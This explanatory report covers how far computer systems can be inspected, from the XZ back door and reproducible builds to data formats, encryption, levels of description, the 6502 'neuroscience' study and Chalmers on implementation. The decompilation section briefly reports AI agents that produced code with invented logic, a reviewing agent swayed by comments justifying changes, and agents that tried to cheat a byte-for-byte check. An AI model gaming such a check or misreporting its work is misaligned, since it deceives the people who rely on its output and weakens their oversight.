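On some systems the remote login program loaded this library, so the back door ended up in a process whose main program had clean source code. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long.

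Anyone rebuilding from the same archive would have reproduced the back door exactly, so reproducible builds alone would not have caught the attack, although some accounts claim otherwise. Catching it would have required comparing the archive with the repository, or comparing builds from both. The March 2026 report from Reproducible Builds covers debaudit, a separate service that checks Debian's source packages themselves.

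A difference between a release archive and its repository is weak evidence of an attack, because packing a release often adds or changes files. Reproducible Builds (2024) noted a mismatch in the source of zsh, a program for typing commands, within months of the XZ discovery. Even finding the right version to compare can be hard. Reproducible Builds describes a study of 2,984 Python packages in which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found that version labels failed to identify the matching repository version for 15% of them. By matching file contents instead, the researchers cut the recorded changes to audit from over 10.3 million to under 65,000.

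### Is closed software opaque?

Customers who install closed-source software can inspect it, although people often call it opaque because the company keeps the source secret. Customers have the machine code, since the processor could not run the program otherwise, and the processor's manual explains the instructions. By Thompson's argument, the machine code is better evidence of what the program does than the source would be. It is harder to understand, though, because compilation usually removes the names and comments and often rearranges the steps. Programs that run only on the company's servers are different, because customers never receive them.

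Hobbyists have been doing something like reproducible builds in reverse for old video games. In matching decompilation, they start with the executable and write new source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code. Many different sources can produce the same bytes, so a match confirms what the program does but can't recover the original source.

Rebuilding a game's source code from its compiled program used to take teams of volunteers years. Tom's Hardware's *Super Smash Bros Melee gets fully decompiled* reports that the work on *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a 2001 game with a main program of 3.88 megabytes, took more than six years and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped to finish it. AI agents rebuilt a test version of *Resident Evil 4* in under seven days, helped by a surviving file with the original names of the functions. They produced over 523,000 lines of code that compile to an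 identical program. PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей* adds that the code revealed the exact formula by which the game secretly adjusts its difficulty. Players had spent 20 years trying to work this out from copies of the running game's memory.

By October 2026 such projects were so common that decomp.dev, a website that tracked them, announced it was closing. Its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, wrote that AI had broken the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

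Rebuilding source code from a compiled program suits AI because a computer can check the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* explains that an agent can write wrong code, compile it, find that the bytes differ from the original, and try again. Maurice Heumann used agents to rebuild a 2009 *Call of Duty* game, at first without this check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that their first month of code was very readable but wrong about the program, with some logic missing and some made up. Another agent was supposed to review the code, but it was swayed by comments justifying the changes. Heumann then added a byte-for-byte check, which the agents at first tried to cheat. After three months, 83% of the game's functions matched the original.

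*Resident Evil 4* had not changed in those 20 years. Its difficulty formula became legible because readers had better tools. But a tool can also give people a working program without helping them understand it. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* reports Encounter's complaint that people were using AI to rush out PC versions of old games, some of them barely functional, and calling them decompilations without understanding the code.

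## When stored data can be read

A processor's manual explains machine code, but no single manual covers stored data. An inspector who can see every bit on a disk may still not know what the bits record without the rule for decoding them.

### Four bytes and five readings

Suppose an inspector finds these four bytes, written in hexadecimal, a notation in which each digit stands for four bits:

42 28 00 00

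Four stored bytes might contain the bits 01000010 00101000 00000000 00000000. Two inspectors with working equipment will agree on every bit, but what the bytes record depends on the rule the inspectors use to interpret them.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit floating-point number, highest byte first | 42.0 |
| Whole number, highest byte first | 1,109,917,696 |
| Whole number, lowest byte first | 10,306 |
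| Text, one character per byte | "B(" and two empty characters |
| Instructions for the 6502 processor | the chip locks up at the first byte |

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. The first bit gives the sign, and here it is 0, for positive. The next eight bits, 10000100, represent 132, and subtracting 127, as the standard specifies, gives an exponent of 5. The remaining bits begin 0101 and come after an unwritten "1.", making the binary number 1.0101, which equals 1 + 1/4 + 1/16, or 1.3125. Multiplying 1.3125 by 2 to the power of 5 gives 42.

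Nothing in the four bytes shows which of these rules to use. A file can include a label that identifies its format. PNG image files, for example, start with a byte that isn't text, followed by the letters "PNG". But the label is also made of bytes, so it helps only readers who already know how to read it.

Even knowing the right number format may not be enough to understand stored data. Rusbridge (2007) gives the example of bits that record temperatures, where the reader has to know both that the bits are numbers and that the numbers are degrees Celsius. The gap between decoding data and understanding it is much wider for the weights of a neural network, which anyone with the file can decode into numbers without learning what the numbers do.

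### What archivists keep besides the bits

Archivists have to keep data readable for people who may not be born yet. Their standard model for this is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a body of space agencies, wrote it, and the International Organization for Standardization publishes it as ISO 14721. The third edition, titled *Space Data System Practices*, appeared in March 2025.

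In its draft of that edition, CCSDS (2020) uses "representation information" to mean whatever turns bits into something a reader can understand. For a file of map coordinates, this includes the character code that turns bytes into characters, the position of each number in the file, and the fact that the numbers are degrees of latitude and longitude. Representation information is usually data too, so it needs representation information of its own. For example, the document that defines the character code is written in some language and may be in another file.

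The chain ends when it reaches something the readers already know, such as English. Each archive therefore has to decide who its readers are, known in the model as the designated community. Information is "independently understandable" if this community can understand it without special resources that are not widely available, "including named individuals". An archive does not meet this standard if its users have to ask the scientist who took the measurements to explain them.

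By this definition, the same file can be readable for astronomers and unreadable for historians. It can also become unreadable, with every bit intact, if the community's knowledge changes. *OAIS Version 3 Draft Updates* (Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case in which readers already know everything they need, so the representation information can be a statement that nothing more is necessary for now. It still advises archives to collect what representation information they can at the start, since rediscovering it later will probably cost more.

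A weakness of the definition is that an archive could meet it by choosing a very narrow community. The new edition adds "preservation objectives", which are specific aims that can be tested, such as calculating electron density in the upper atmosphere from old measurements and comparing the result with an earlier one. According to ISO, they are meant to make "independently understandable" more consistently testable. The tests can show whether the chosen readers can use the data, but they don't stop an archive from choosing few readers or easy aims.

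CCSDS also warns archives not to rely on software that opens the files, because working software is harder to preserve than documents. Archivists need "transparency to the bit level", which CCSDS notes runs counter to a style of programming that tries to hide such details. Hiding a component's internal details is helpful while the component works, but it leaves later readers with little information once the component is gone.

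### A cemetery in code

The Newham Museum Archaeological Service in London closed in 1998, and its digital records went to the Archaeology Data Service in York. The Archaeology Data Service's *Newham Museum Archaeology Project Archives* (2000) describes roughly 230 floppy disks holding over 6,000 files from about ten years of fieldwork.

About 5% of the files were already corrupt when they arrived. The staff could copy some 900 others bit for bit but not decode them, because they couldn't identify the formats. The worst losses were in files that opened normally. Several catalogues of small finds didn't indicate which of more than 150 excavations they came from. For one large cemetery, the archaeologists had recorded each bone with a descriptive code, but the list explaining the codes was missing. Out of several hundred burials, the only bone the staff could identify with certainty was a kneecap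 that somebody had mentioned in a comment.

Specialists can often recover data from old disks. Popular Science's *The archivist preserving decaying floppy disks* reports that Leontien Talboom of Cambridge University Library, working with hobbyists who build disk-reading tools, has recovered data from hundreds of disks, including lectures by Stephen Hawking. The cemetery's staff could already read the files and lacked only the list, so better disk drives would not have helped them.

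Data from at least one of the biology experiments on NASA's Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, survived on microfilm and in the printouts of Patricia Ann Straat, one of the investigators. Staff typed the numbers in by hand for the Planetary Data System's *Archive of Viking Lander 1 and 2 Labeled Release Biology Experiment Data*. The archive mentions no unreadable tapes, though people often say that NASA forgot the format of its Viking tapes. It did depend on Straat for its definition of the mission clock, which gives the time of every measurement. She supplied the definition in a personal communication in 2000.

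### Making data unreadable on purpose

Encryption uses a key to change a message so that only somebody with the right key can change it back. The one-time pad is the easiest method to analyse. It needs a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. On paper, the sender numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again at A after passing Z.

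Suppose a stockbroker encrypts the message HOLD with the key QFXM. Counting from A as 0, H is 7 and Q is 16, which add up to 23, or X. Adding the other letters the same way, and returning to A after Z, gives XTIP. An eavesdropper who tries the key QFXM on XTIP will get HOLD, but the key FPXE gives SELL. There are 456,976 possible four-letter messages, and exactly one key turns XTIP into each of them.

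The broker chose the key at random, so all these keys were equally likely. Whatever the message m is, the probability that it would be encrypted as XTIP is therefore 1 in 456,976. Since the ciphertext c is equally probable for every message, seeing it gives no reason to favour any of them:

P(m | c) = P(m)

The eavesdropper learns only the length of the message, as Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s. More computing power doesn't help, because a search through all the keys would produce every possible message of that length once. Anyone can read the letters XTIP, but nobody can recover the message from them alone, even in principle.

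The ciphertext is unreadable only while the key is out of reach. If the key is in the machine's memory, a person who can read memory out of the chip can decode the message. The key, QFXM, is also just four random letters, so the message can be recovered only from the key and the ciphertext together.

Ordinary ciphers use a short key for messages of any length. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. But for a message much longer than the key, a wrong key almost always produces gibberish, so a complete search would identify the right message. The ciphertext therefore determines the content, which stays hidden only because recovering it takes too much computation. By this report's definition, the message is inspectable in principle.

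That definition fits longer keys somewhat less well. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Trying every key may therefore be physically impossible, not just impractical. But a mathematician might still find a shortcut that avoids the search, whereas Shannon's proof rules out any shortcut for the one-time pad.

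### Computing on numbers that nobody watching can read

A machine can also process data that remain encrypted. Suppose the shopkeeper wants a distant computer to add her 19 and 23 boxes without revealing either number. She picks two random numbers below 1,000, say 504 and 871, and sends 523 and 894. The computer adds them and keeps only the last three digits, 417. She adds her two random numbers the same way to get 375, then subtracts that from 417 to get 42. Each number she sent was encrypted with a one-time pad, so the computer's owner learns nothing about her stock.

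This method doesn't work for multiplication. The product of 523 and 894 includes the terms 19 × 871 and 23 × 504, which she could not subtract without already knowing 19 and 23. In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic encryption method, which allows any number of additions and multiplications. On single bits, adding without a carry is XOR, and multiplying is AND. Circuits of these two gates, with a constant 1, can carry out any computation.

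Gentry's method adds a little random noise to each encrypted bit. The noise grows with every operation and would eventually make the answer impossible to recover. To reduce it, the machine runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise. The method is much slower than ordinary computation, and its secrecy depends on hard mathematical problems remaining impractical to solve.

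An observer of such a machine could read its program, record every voltage and correctly predict every later state, but still not know whether the shop has 42 boxes or none. If the shopkeeper also encrypted the program and had the machine run it through a general-purpose interpreter, the observer would know little more than an upper limit on the program's size and running time. The observer can still inspect the whole machine, but it is not legible to someone who wants to know what its states represent.

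### Is the meaning in the data?

Long files can contain enough order for a reader to work out the rule for decoding them. This is a good reason to doubt the idea, suggested by the four bytes and the one-time pad, that bits have no meaning until somebody decodes them. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, without a key or a text in two languages.

Shannon calculated how much ciphertext a codebreaker needs to identify the key. If a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, or roughly 88 bits of uncertainty. A random letter would carry 4.7 bits of information, but English is so regular that each letter carries only about 1.5. Each letter of ciphertext therefore gives about 3.2 bits of information about the key, and 28 letters are usually enough to leave only one possible key.

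If a short rule makes sense of a long file, the structure was almost certainly in the file already. For any file, some rule will turn it into *Hamlet*, but a rule that did this to the Newham records would have to contain *Hamlet* itself.

The order in a file can narrow down its meaning without settling it. An anatomist studying the cemetery records might notice a group of codes that occurs up to 24 times per skeleton and guess that they stand for ribs. But swapping the codes for left and right would leave the file just as orderly, so the anatomist could not tell from the file alone which was which. Ventris also had to bring a knowledge of Greek to the tablets. For decades scholars could sound out many signs in Linear A, a related script, but could not understand the texts because they didn't know the language.

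In the OAIS model, information comes from data together with its decoder, called Representation Information: "Data interpreted using its Representation Information yields Information." The best evidence for this view is the one-time pad, a cipher whose keys are all as long as the message. No key is simpler than the rest, so patterns in the encrypted file can't help a reader choose among them. The view also fits archivists' work. William Kilbride of the Digital Preservation Coalition thinks representation information is what distinguishes digital preservation from every other kind of content management. But a decoder is also data, which somebody or something has to decode.

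Ludwig Wittgenstein offered a way out of this regress in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He argued that people can interpret any rule in different ways, so at some point they must follow it without a further interpretation, and what they do shows how they understand it. Something similar happens in a computer. The four bytes represent 42.0 when a program sends them to the circuit that adds floating-point numbers, and the circuit needs no description of the format. The 42 refers to boxes because the shopkeeper raises it when boxes arrive and orders more when it gets low. The same bits could refer to chairs if she used the program to track chairs instead.

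One objection to the use view is that the Newham records did not lose their meaning when the service closed and people stopped using them. One reply is that past use had fixed the meaning, and the missing list mattered because it recorded that use. This reply is convincing, and it also explains why the order in a file could never distinguish left from right.

For many questions about a computer, though, the data and the decoder are enough. Someone who can inspect all of a running machine usually has both, because the programs that use the data are also in memory. By tracing those programs, the inspector can learn that a pattern is a number and which instructions change it, but perhaps not that the number counts boxes.

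## Levels of description

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system. The shopkeeper's stock-keeping program, for example, can be described in terms of numbers or in terms of boxes. The same system can be easy to follow at one level and impossible to follow at another, so whether it is transparent depends on the level.

A small chess program examines all its legal moves, all the opponent's replies, and all its own moves after that. It scores each resulting position by adding up its pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracting the opponent's total. It then plays the move with the best score, assuming the opponent will choose the most damaging reply.

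In one game the program takes an undefended pawn with its queen. The opponent replies by trapping the queen, then captures it on the next turn. Why did the program take the pawn?

### Explaining the lost queen

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, gave the best-known division into levels in his book *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and the steps it takes from input to output. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

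Marr illustrated this with a cash register. It computes addition because shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods doesn't matter. Marr argued that only addition fits all of these rules. Whether the register works in decimal or binary belongs to the algorithmic level, and whether it uses toothed wheels or transistors belongs to the implementational level.

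At the computational level, the chess program is supposed to find the move most likely to win. This goal explains why it takes undefended pawns, but not why it loses its queen. The algorithmic level explains the loss. The program searches only three turns ahead and the queen is captured on the fourth, so it evaluates the sequence as winning a pawn. An opponent who knows this can win again with another trap that takes four turns. At the implementational level, the transistors produce the same mistake through a vast number of tiny steps, and few readers would find the reason there. A chess algorithm can also run without transistors. In 1952 Alan Turing worked out the moves of his own chess program on paper in a game against a colleague.

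In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a chess computer to introduce three levels of description, which differ in how people predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, they use the system's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, they assume that its parts will work as the designers intended. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

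An opponent who takes the intentional stance towards the small chess program won't expect it to give up a queen for a pawn. They could predict the blunder from the design stance, or from the physical stance if they could follow billions of voltage changes. Dennett thought that the best programs of his day were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to ask what the most rational move would be. This helps less against a program much stronger than the opponent, who can be confident that it will win but can't predict its moves without being able to find them too.

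Marr and Dennett each name three levels. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), allows as many levels as people have purposes. Each of his levels is a set of observables, which are variables with a stated range of values and a stated meaning. A wine taster might record colour and aroma, while a buyer records region, vintage and price. Neither set is above the other, and they may share no observables. Floridi wants people to state their observables before they ask a question.

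When a chess program blunders its queen, a record of the piece positions shows the mistake but not the reason for it. Adding the score of each possible move shows that the program follows a simple rule of playing the highest-scoring move. Adding the search depth explains why the score was wrong. These two additions are enough to make the program legible for the purpose of explaining the blunder. Recording the voltage of every transistor as well would add billions of variables, improve predictions only if the hardware failed, and not help most readers understand the mistake.

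### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

Scientists who rely on large programs face a similar choice about what they need to know. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. She sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people.

Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows. Creel's main example is climate models, which teams assemble from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, vegetation and more. To make the parts run together, programmers add kludges, which are local fixes with no basis in climate theory. Because of these kludges, the model may follow a different algorithm from the tidy one it appears to have.

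Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, calculated the same model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB. By Creel's account, the comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, although both packages were widely used. She explains that such errors can go unnoticed because a programmer may call a ready-made integration function without knowing how it treats an unusual type of data. The function still returns a number, so the programmer has no sign that it did the wrong calculation.

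Run transparency is knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescopes' memory. As with the voting computer in Schaerbeek, nobody could find such an error by reading the code, because the code doesn't contain it. Creel also includes errors that come from the data. Some American courts use risk scores based partly on a person's earlier arrests. If the police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the scores will carry over that bias, but nobody will find it by reading the code.

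Creel argues that one kind of transparency never guarantees another. Someone who knows the algorithm may not know the code, since programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways. Someone who knows both may still miss a bit that flipped while the program was running. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had suggested that breaking a model into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm. Creel replies that people can always trace a program's steps, but this doesn't tell them how the steps work together. A full trace might take longer than a lifetime, and it would cover only one of infinitely many inputs. Someone could follow every instruction that led a chess program to lose its queen without noticing that its search always stops after three turns.

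This is a good argument against relying on traces, but it doesn't fully establish that the three kinds are independent. By Creel's own definition, structural transparency requires understanding how the code realises the algorithm, not just reading the code. It is hard to see how anyone could do that without knowing which algorithm it is. Structural transparency therefore probably requires functional transparency, though functional transparency can exist without it.

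Her practical advice holds even if the kinds of transparency aren't fully independent. She recommends working out which kind a task needs and aiming for that. One of her examples is LIME, a program that explains individual decisions by other programs. If a medical system diagnoses flu, LIME varies the patient's record and fits a simple formula to the system's answers. It might report that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue mattered most. The medical system never used that formula, so LIME would be little help in repairing the system, but it would help a doctor judge whether the diagnosis rests on sensible symptoms.

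### Who needs which level

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) turns Marr's levels into questions that different people ask about a system. The questions are what the system does and why at the computational level, how it does it at the algorithmic level, and where in the hardware it happens at the implementational level.

His example is a bank's program for assessing loan applications. The clerk who enters the data needs to know what the program does, including the format it expects for a date of birth. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high financial risk. Applicants want to know why they got that result, and regulators want to know whether the program treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. The developers need to know how the program works so they can change it.

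Zednik concludes that many of these people get transparency by "looking out" at the world the system deals with, rather than by looking inside it. But they may still depend on someone who can look inside. Zednik retells a story, probably untrue, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks were taken on sunny days and those of enemy tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. From outside, its answers looked right. A technique that works backwards through the network to find which parts of the picture counted most would probably have pointed to the clouds. The officer deciding whether to fire needs to know this, but depends on a specialist with access to the network's internals to find it out.

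Attackers often need a lower-level description of a system than the one its designers had in mind. The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes hackers as people who ignore the convenient description of a system and work with the one underneath. Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, treat a game as a collection of memory locations rather than a world with walls and speed limits. By deliberately overloading the memory, they can move in ways that the game's rules forbid and that can't be explained in terms of walls.

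### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

The level people start from would matter much less if complete knowledge of a lower level also gave them the higher ones. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), Joshua Brown uses a thought experiment to cast doubt on this idea. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with no picture all have damaged video cards. Brown asks whether she now understands how a computer works.

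In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, whose every transistor they could record and alter. Engineers already understand this chip, so the methods could be judged by whether they led towards the engineers' description of it. In that description, the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the right units, such as the arithmetic unit or the registers, which are small stores for the numbers in use. The units consist of smaller circuits such as adders, the adders are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors.

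Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviour. They simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, partly because the simulator was too slow.

Neuroscientists learn about a brain region by studying what people or animals can't do after it is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

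| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game stopped | 1,565 |
| One game stopped | 186 |
| Two games stopped | 200 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |

These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the chip. Engineers know that no transistor in the 6502 is specific to a game, although some of the 186 seem to be "*Donkey Kong* transistors". Each transistor is part of a general-purpose circuit such as an adder, and testing a different game would probably have produced a different list.

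The results show which single faults of this type would let the chip start each game, which could matter to someone deciding whether a faulty chip is still usable, but they don't show how the chip works.

The other analyses also produced results that looked like findings:

- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into types by their connections. It picked out the ones that hold a stored value and others that mostly reverse a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a mixture of local and wider circuitry.
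- **Single transistors.** Some neurons fire most for a particular stimulus, so Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on at different brightnesses of the latest pixel on the screen. A few showed strong preferences. None of the five they displayed had a direct role in setting the brightness.
- **Pairs of transistors.** Most pairs in a sample of 64 showed little or no correlation, which suggested that the transistors worked independently. A model based on that assumption failed badly at predicting the activity of the whole group. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in brains.
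- **Regions.** The average activity of each region had rhythms much like those of a brain. On the chip they were by-products of the computation and gave little information about it.
- **Influence between regions.** Granger causality, a statistical method, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall* it missed the effect in the opposite direction. In *Donkey Kong* it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.
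- **The whole chip.** Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they explain little about how it processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that, with their current approaches, neuroscientists would not understand a microprocessor however much data they had.

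### Could anything have worked?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported that early reactions to the work were divided. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador largely agreed with it, but his fellow neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Sejnowski objected that a processor can run any program without changing its hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware", and learning changes the connections.

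A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, develops a similar objection. Engineers designed each layer of a computer to work without depending on the internal details of the others. The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, and the same processor could run payroll software, so there was little reason to expect a transistor to track anything in the game. Learning, however, adjusts all of a brain or neural network together, and the parts often do track things in the outside world, such as a particular face. The essay points out that the same tools have found many interpretable parts inside language models, and that researchers can steer the models by changing those parts.

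This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions about brains from the 6502. It is a much weaker defence of the idea that complete low-level data is enough, because it explains why data from one layer of a computer reveals so little about another. The essay also accepts that finding and steering such parts does not thoroughly explain how a brain or a language model produces its results.

Jonas and Kording thought that better-chosen tasks would have helped. A game uses most of the chip's abilities at once. If the chip had done the same arithmetic operation at every step, damaging a transistor would have revealed more about what it does. They could have written such a program for the 6502, but chose games because neuroscientists rarely manage to isolate a single computation in a brain. They also used mostly classic methods, and Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a Chicago rehabilitation hospital, noted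 in its summary that they did not try every method available.

Kording later returned to the same chip and games with a better method in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). They first found the true links between transistors by changing each one and recording which others reacted within half a clock cycle. They then trained a neural network to spot these links from ordinary recordings alone, and tested it on transistors left out of training. The task is hard because real links are rare; in one stretch of activity, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had one.

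Their measure was average precision, which is 1 when a method ranks every real link above every false one. Random guessing would score about 0.01 in that stretch. On *Donkey Kong*, Granger causality scored 0.13 and the trained network scored 0.48. Without further training, the network scored 0.44 on *Pitfall* and 0.49 on *Space Invaders*.

So part of the 2017 failure was due to weak methods. But the newer method learned from links that the researchers already knew, and nobody has a comparable set of known links for a whole brain. Even a perfect result would only have been a list of links, and Jonas and Kording already had the complete wiring diagram, though it didn't show the directions of cause and effect. The list would also vary over time, since changing transistor 452 affected hardly any others at one moment and a large number at another.

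Knowing what to look for seems to help more. Jonas and Kording remarked that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. Zednik describes a study by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues that took this approach. They wanted to know how their neural networks solved nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One method is to finish the inner brackets first, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Another is to keep a running total and flip the signs where necessary, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

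The two algorithms give the same answers, so a network's answers can't show which one it uses. But after reading the 3, a network using the first should be storing −1 and one using the second should be storing 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained further networks to read the stored information, and the results fitted the running total better.

The AI agents that rebuilt old video games also had the original bytes as a clear target. In *No Spec, No Problem*, Aznarez and Borgogno (2026) describe a related success at their security firm, Faraday, where they used AI assistance to recover the instruction set of an undocumented processor and make the device's firmware readable. They are describing their own work, but it shows the kind of case in which people can move from one level to the next, because they knew the processor had an instruction set even though they didn't know its instructions.

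Researchers have since built test cases for neural networks much like the one Jonas and Kording wanted for neuroscience. They translate a known program into a network's weights, then check whether a method can recover the program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to recover complete programs from such weights, and another that extracts readable programs from small trained networks. Methods with mathematical guarantees also work only on small models so far. For large language models, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that explanations usually cover only a narrow set of abilities, prompts or neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the circuits researchers find may be only part of the computation and can be hard to validate.

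Adding detail to a model can make the system it describes harder to understand. *Neurobiological reduction* describes a model of a small circuit in the crustacean nervous system, perhaps the best-understood neural circuit of all. Greenberg and Manor, who built the model, included more types of neuron than usual and could show which interaction the circuit needed to produce its normal rhythm. But the model had almost 50 linked equations, too many for them to explain how the interaction produced the rhythm, so they went back to a simpler model.

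The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the 2017 conclusion. Complete low-level data doesn't produce higher-level understanding by itself, but people can often reach the next level if they have a good guess about what is there and a way to check it. People studying the 6502 could be sure there was a higher level to find, because its designers had planned the chip in terms of registers and adders. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, even the best methods and tasks would fail to find one.

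## When a readable description is true of the machine

A description of a machine can be clear and predict the machine's answers but still be wrong about how the machine works. For example, Hupkes and colleagues considered two algorithms for nested sums that always give the same answers. Only a description of the method the network actually uses would help someone repair it. Philosophers say a machine implements a computation when it actually carries out that computation.

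The obvious test of whether a machine implements a computation is to match each of the machine's physical states with a state of the computation, then check whether the machine's states follow one another in the order the computation prescribes. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this test is far too easy to pass.

### A rock that runs a program

Putnam's argument concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. His example alternates between two states, A and B. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1996), explains how the construction works for a rock.

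1. Choose a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07, and divide it into seven minutes. The automaton should go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
2. Consider the rock's complete physical state at each moment, in perfect detail. Putnam argues that the rock is never in the same complete state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from outside always affect it.
3. Collect all the complete states the rock passes through in the first minute and call the collection s1. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s7. No complete state is in two collections.
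4. Define physical state *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and physical state *b* as being in s2, s4 or s6.
5. Match *a* with A and *b* with B.

Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any finite-state automaton without inputs and any object that never repeats a state. John Searle similarly argued, in less detail, that under the right interpretation his wall implements WordStar, an early word processor.

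Putnam and Searle were arguing about minds. If having a mind is a matter of running the right program, and rocks run every program, then rocks have minds. Their argument also raises a problem for the idea of a legible machine. If every description is true of every object, a reader learns nothing about a machine from finding that a description is true of it. All the information is in the mapping, as it is in the rule that turns the Newham records into *Hamlet*. Somebody has to work out the automaton's steps before knowing which minutes to label A.

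### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers accepts that the rock never repeats a state, but he denies that it implements the automaton. The rule "A is followed by B" means that the machine would go from A to B whenever it was in A, not just that it did so once. Putnam's mapping covers only what happened in those seven minutes. If a cloud had passed over the rock at 12:03, the rock might have entered a complete state outside all seven collections. An automaton may also have states that don't come up in a particular run, and Putnam's mapping doesn't match these to any states of the rock.

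Chalmers then repairs the argument himself. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's readings can stand for A, B, A and so on. If the automaton also has states C and D that this run never reaches, the readings with the dial at 2 can stand for those. The automaton's rules then hold even for states that never occurred, because the clock would have run the same way at any dial setting. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that takes no inputs.

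Chalmers concludes that these automata have too little structure to be interesting, since each state can lead to only one other. Adding inputs gives them more structure, but not enough. One machine might answer 0 to every number, while another works out whether each number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. If the first machine has a dial and a complete record of its inputs, someone can calculate which state the second would have reached for each possible record, and match the record to that state. By this standard, the first machine also tests for primes.

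Chalmers's solution is to use a combinatorial state automaton, whose state has several components. The next value of each component can depend on the current values of the others. Each component must correspond to a separate physical region of the machine, and the regions must produce the right next state for every combination of values, including combinations that never occurred. The shopkeeper's stock-keeping program meets these requirements. If someone changed the stored 19 to 30 just before the addition, the screen would show 53. Searle's wall almost certainly has no set of regions that would respond to changes in the way WordStar requires.

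A false implementation is still possible in principle. Each region would have to store the entire previous state, so an object with three components would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers concludes that no object we could ever meet is a false implementation, but he admits that his definition wrongly accepts imaginary ones, and he leaves the missing condition for others to find.

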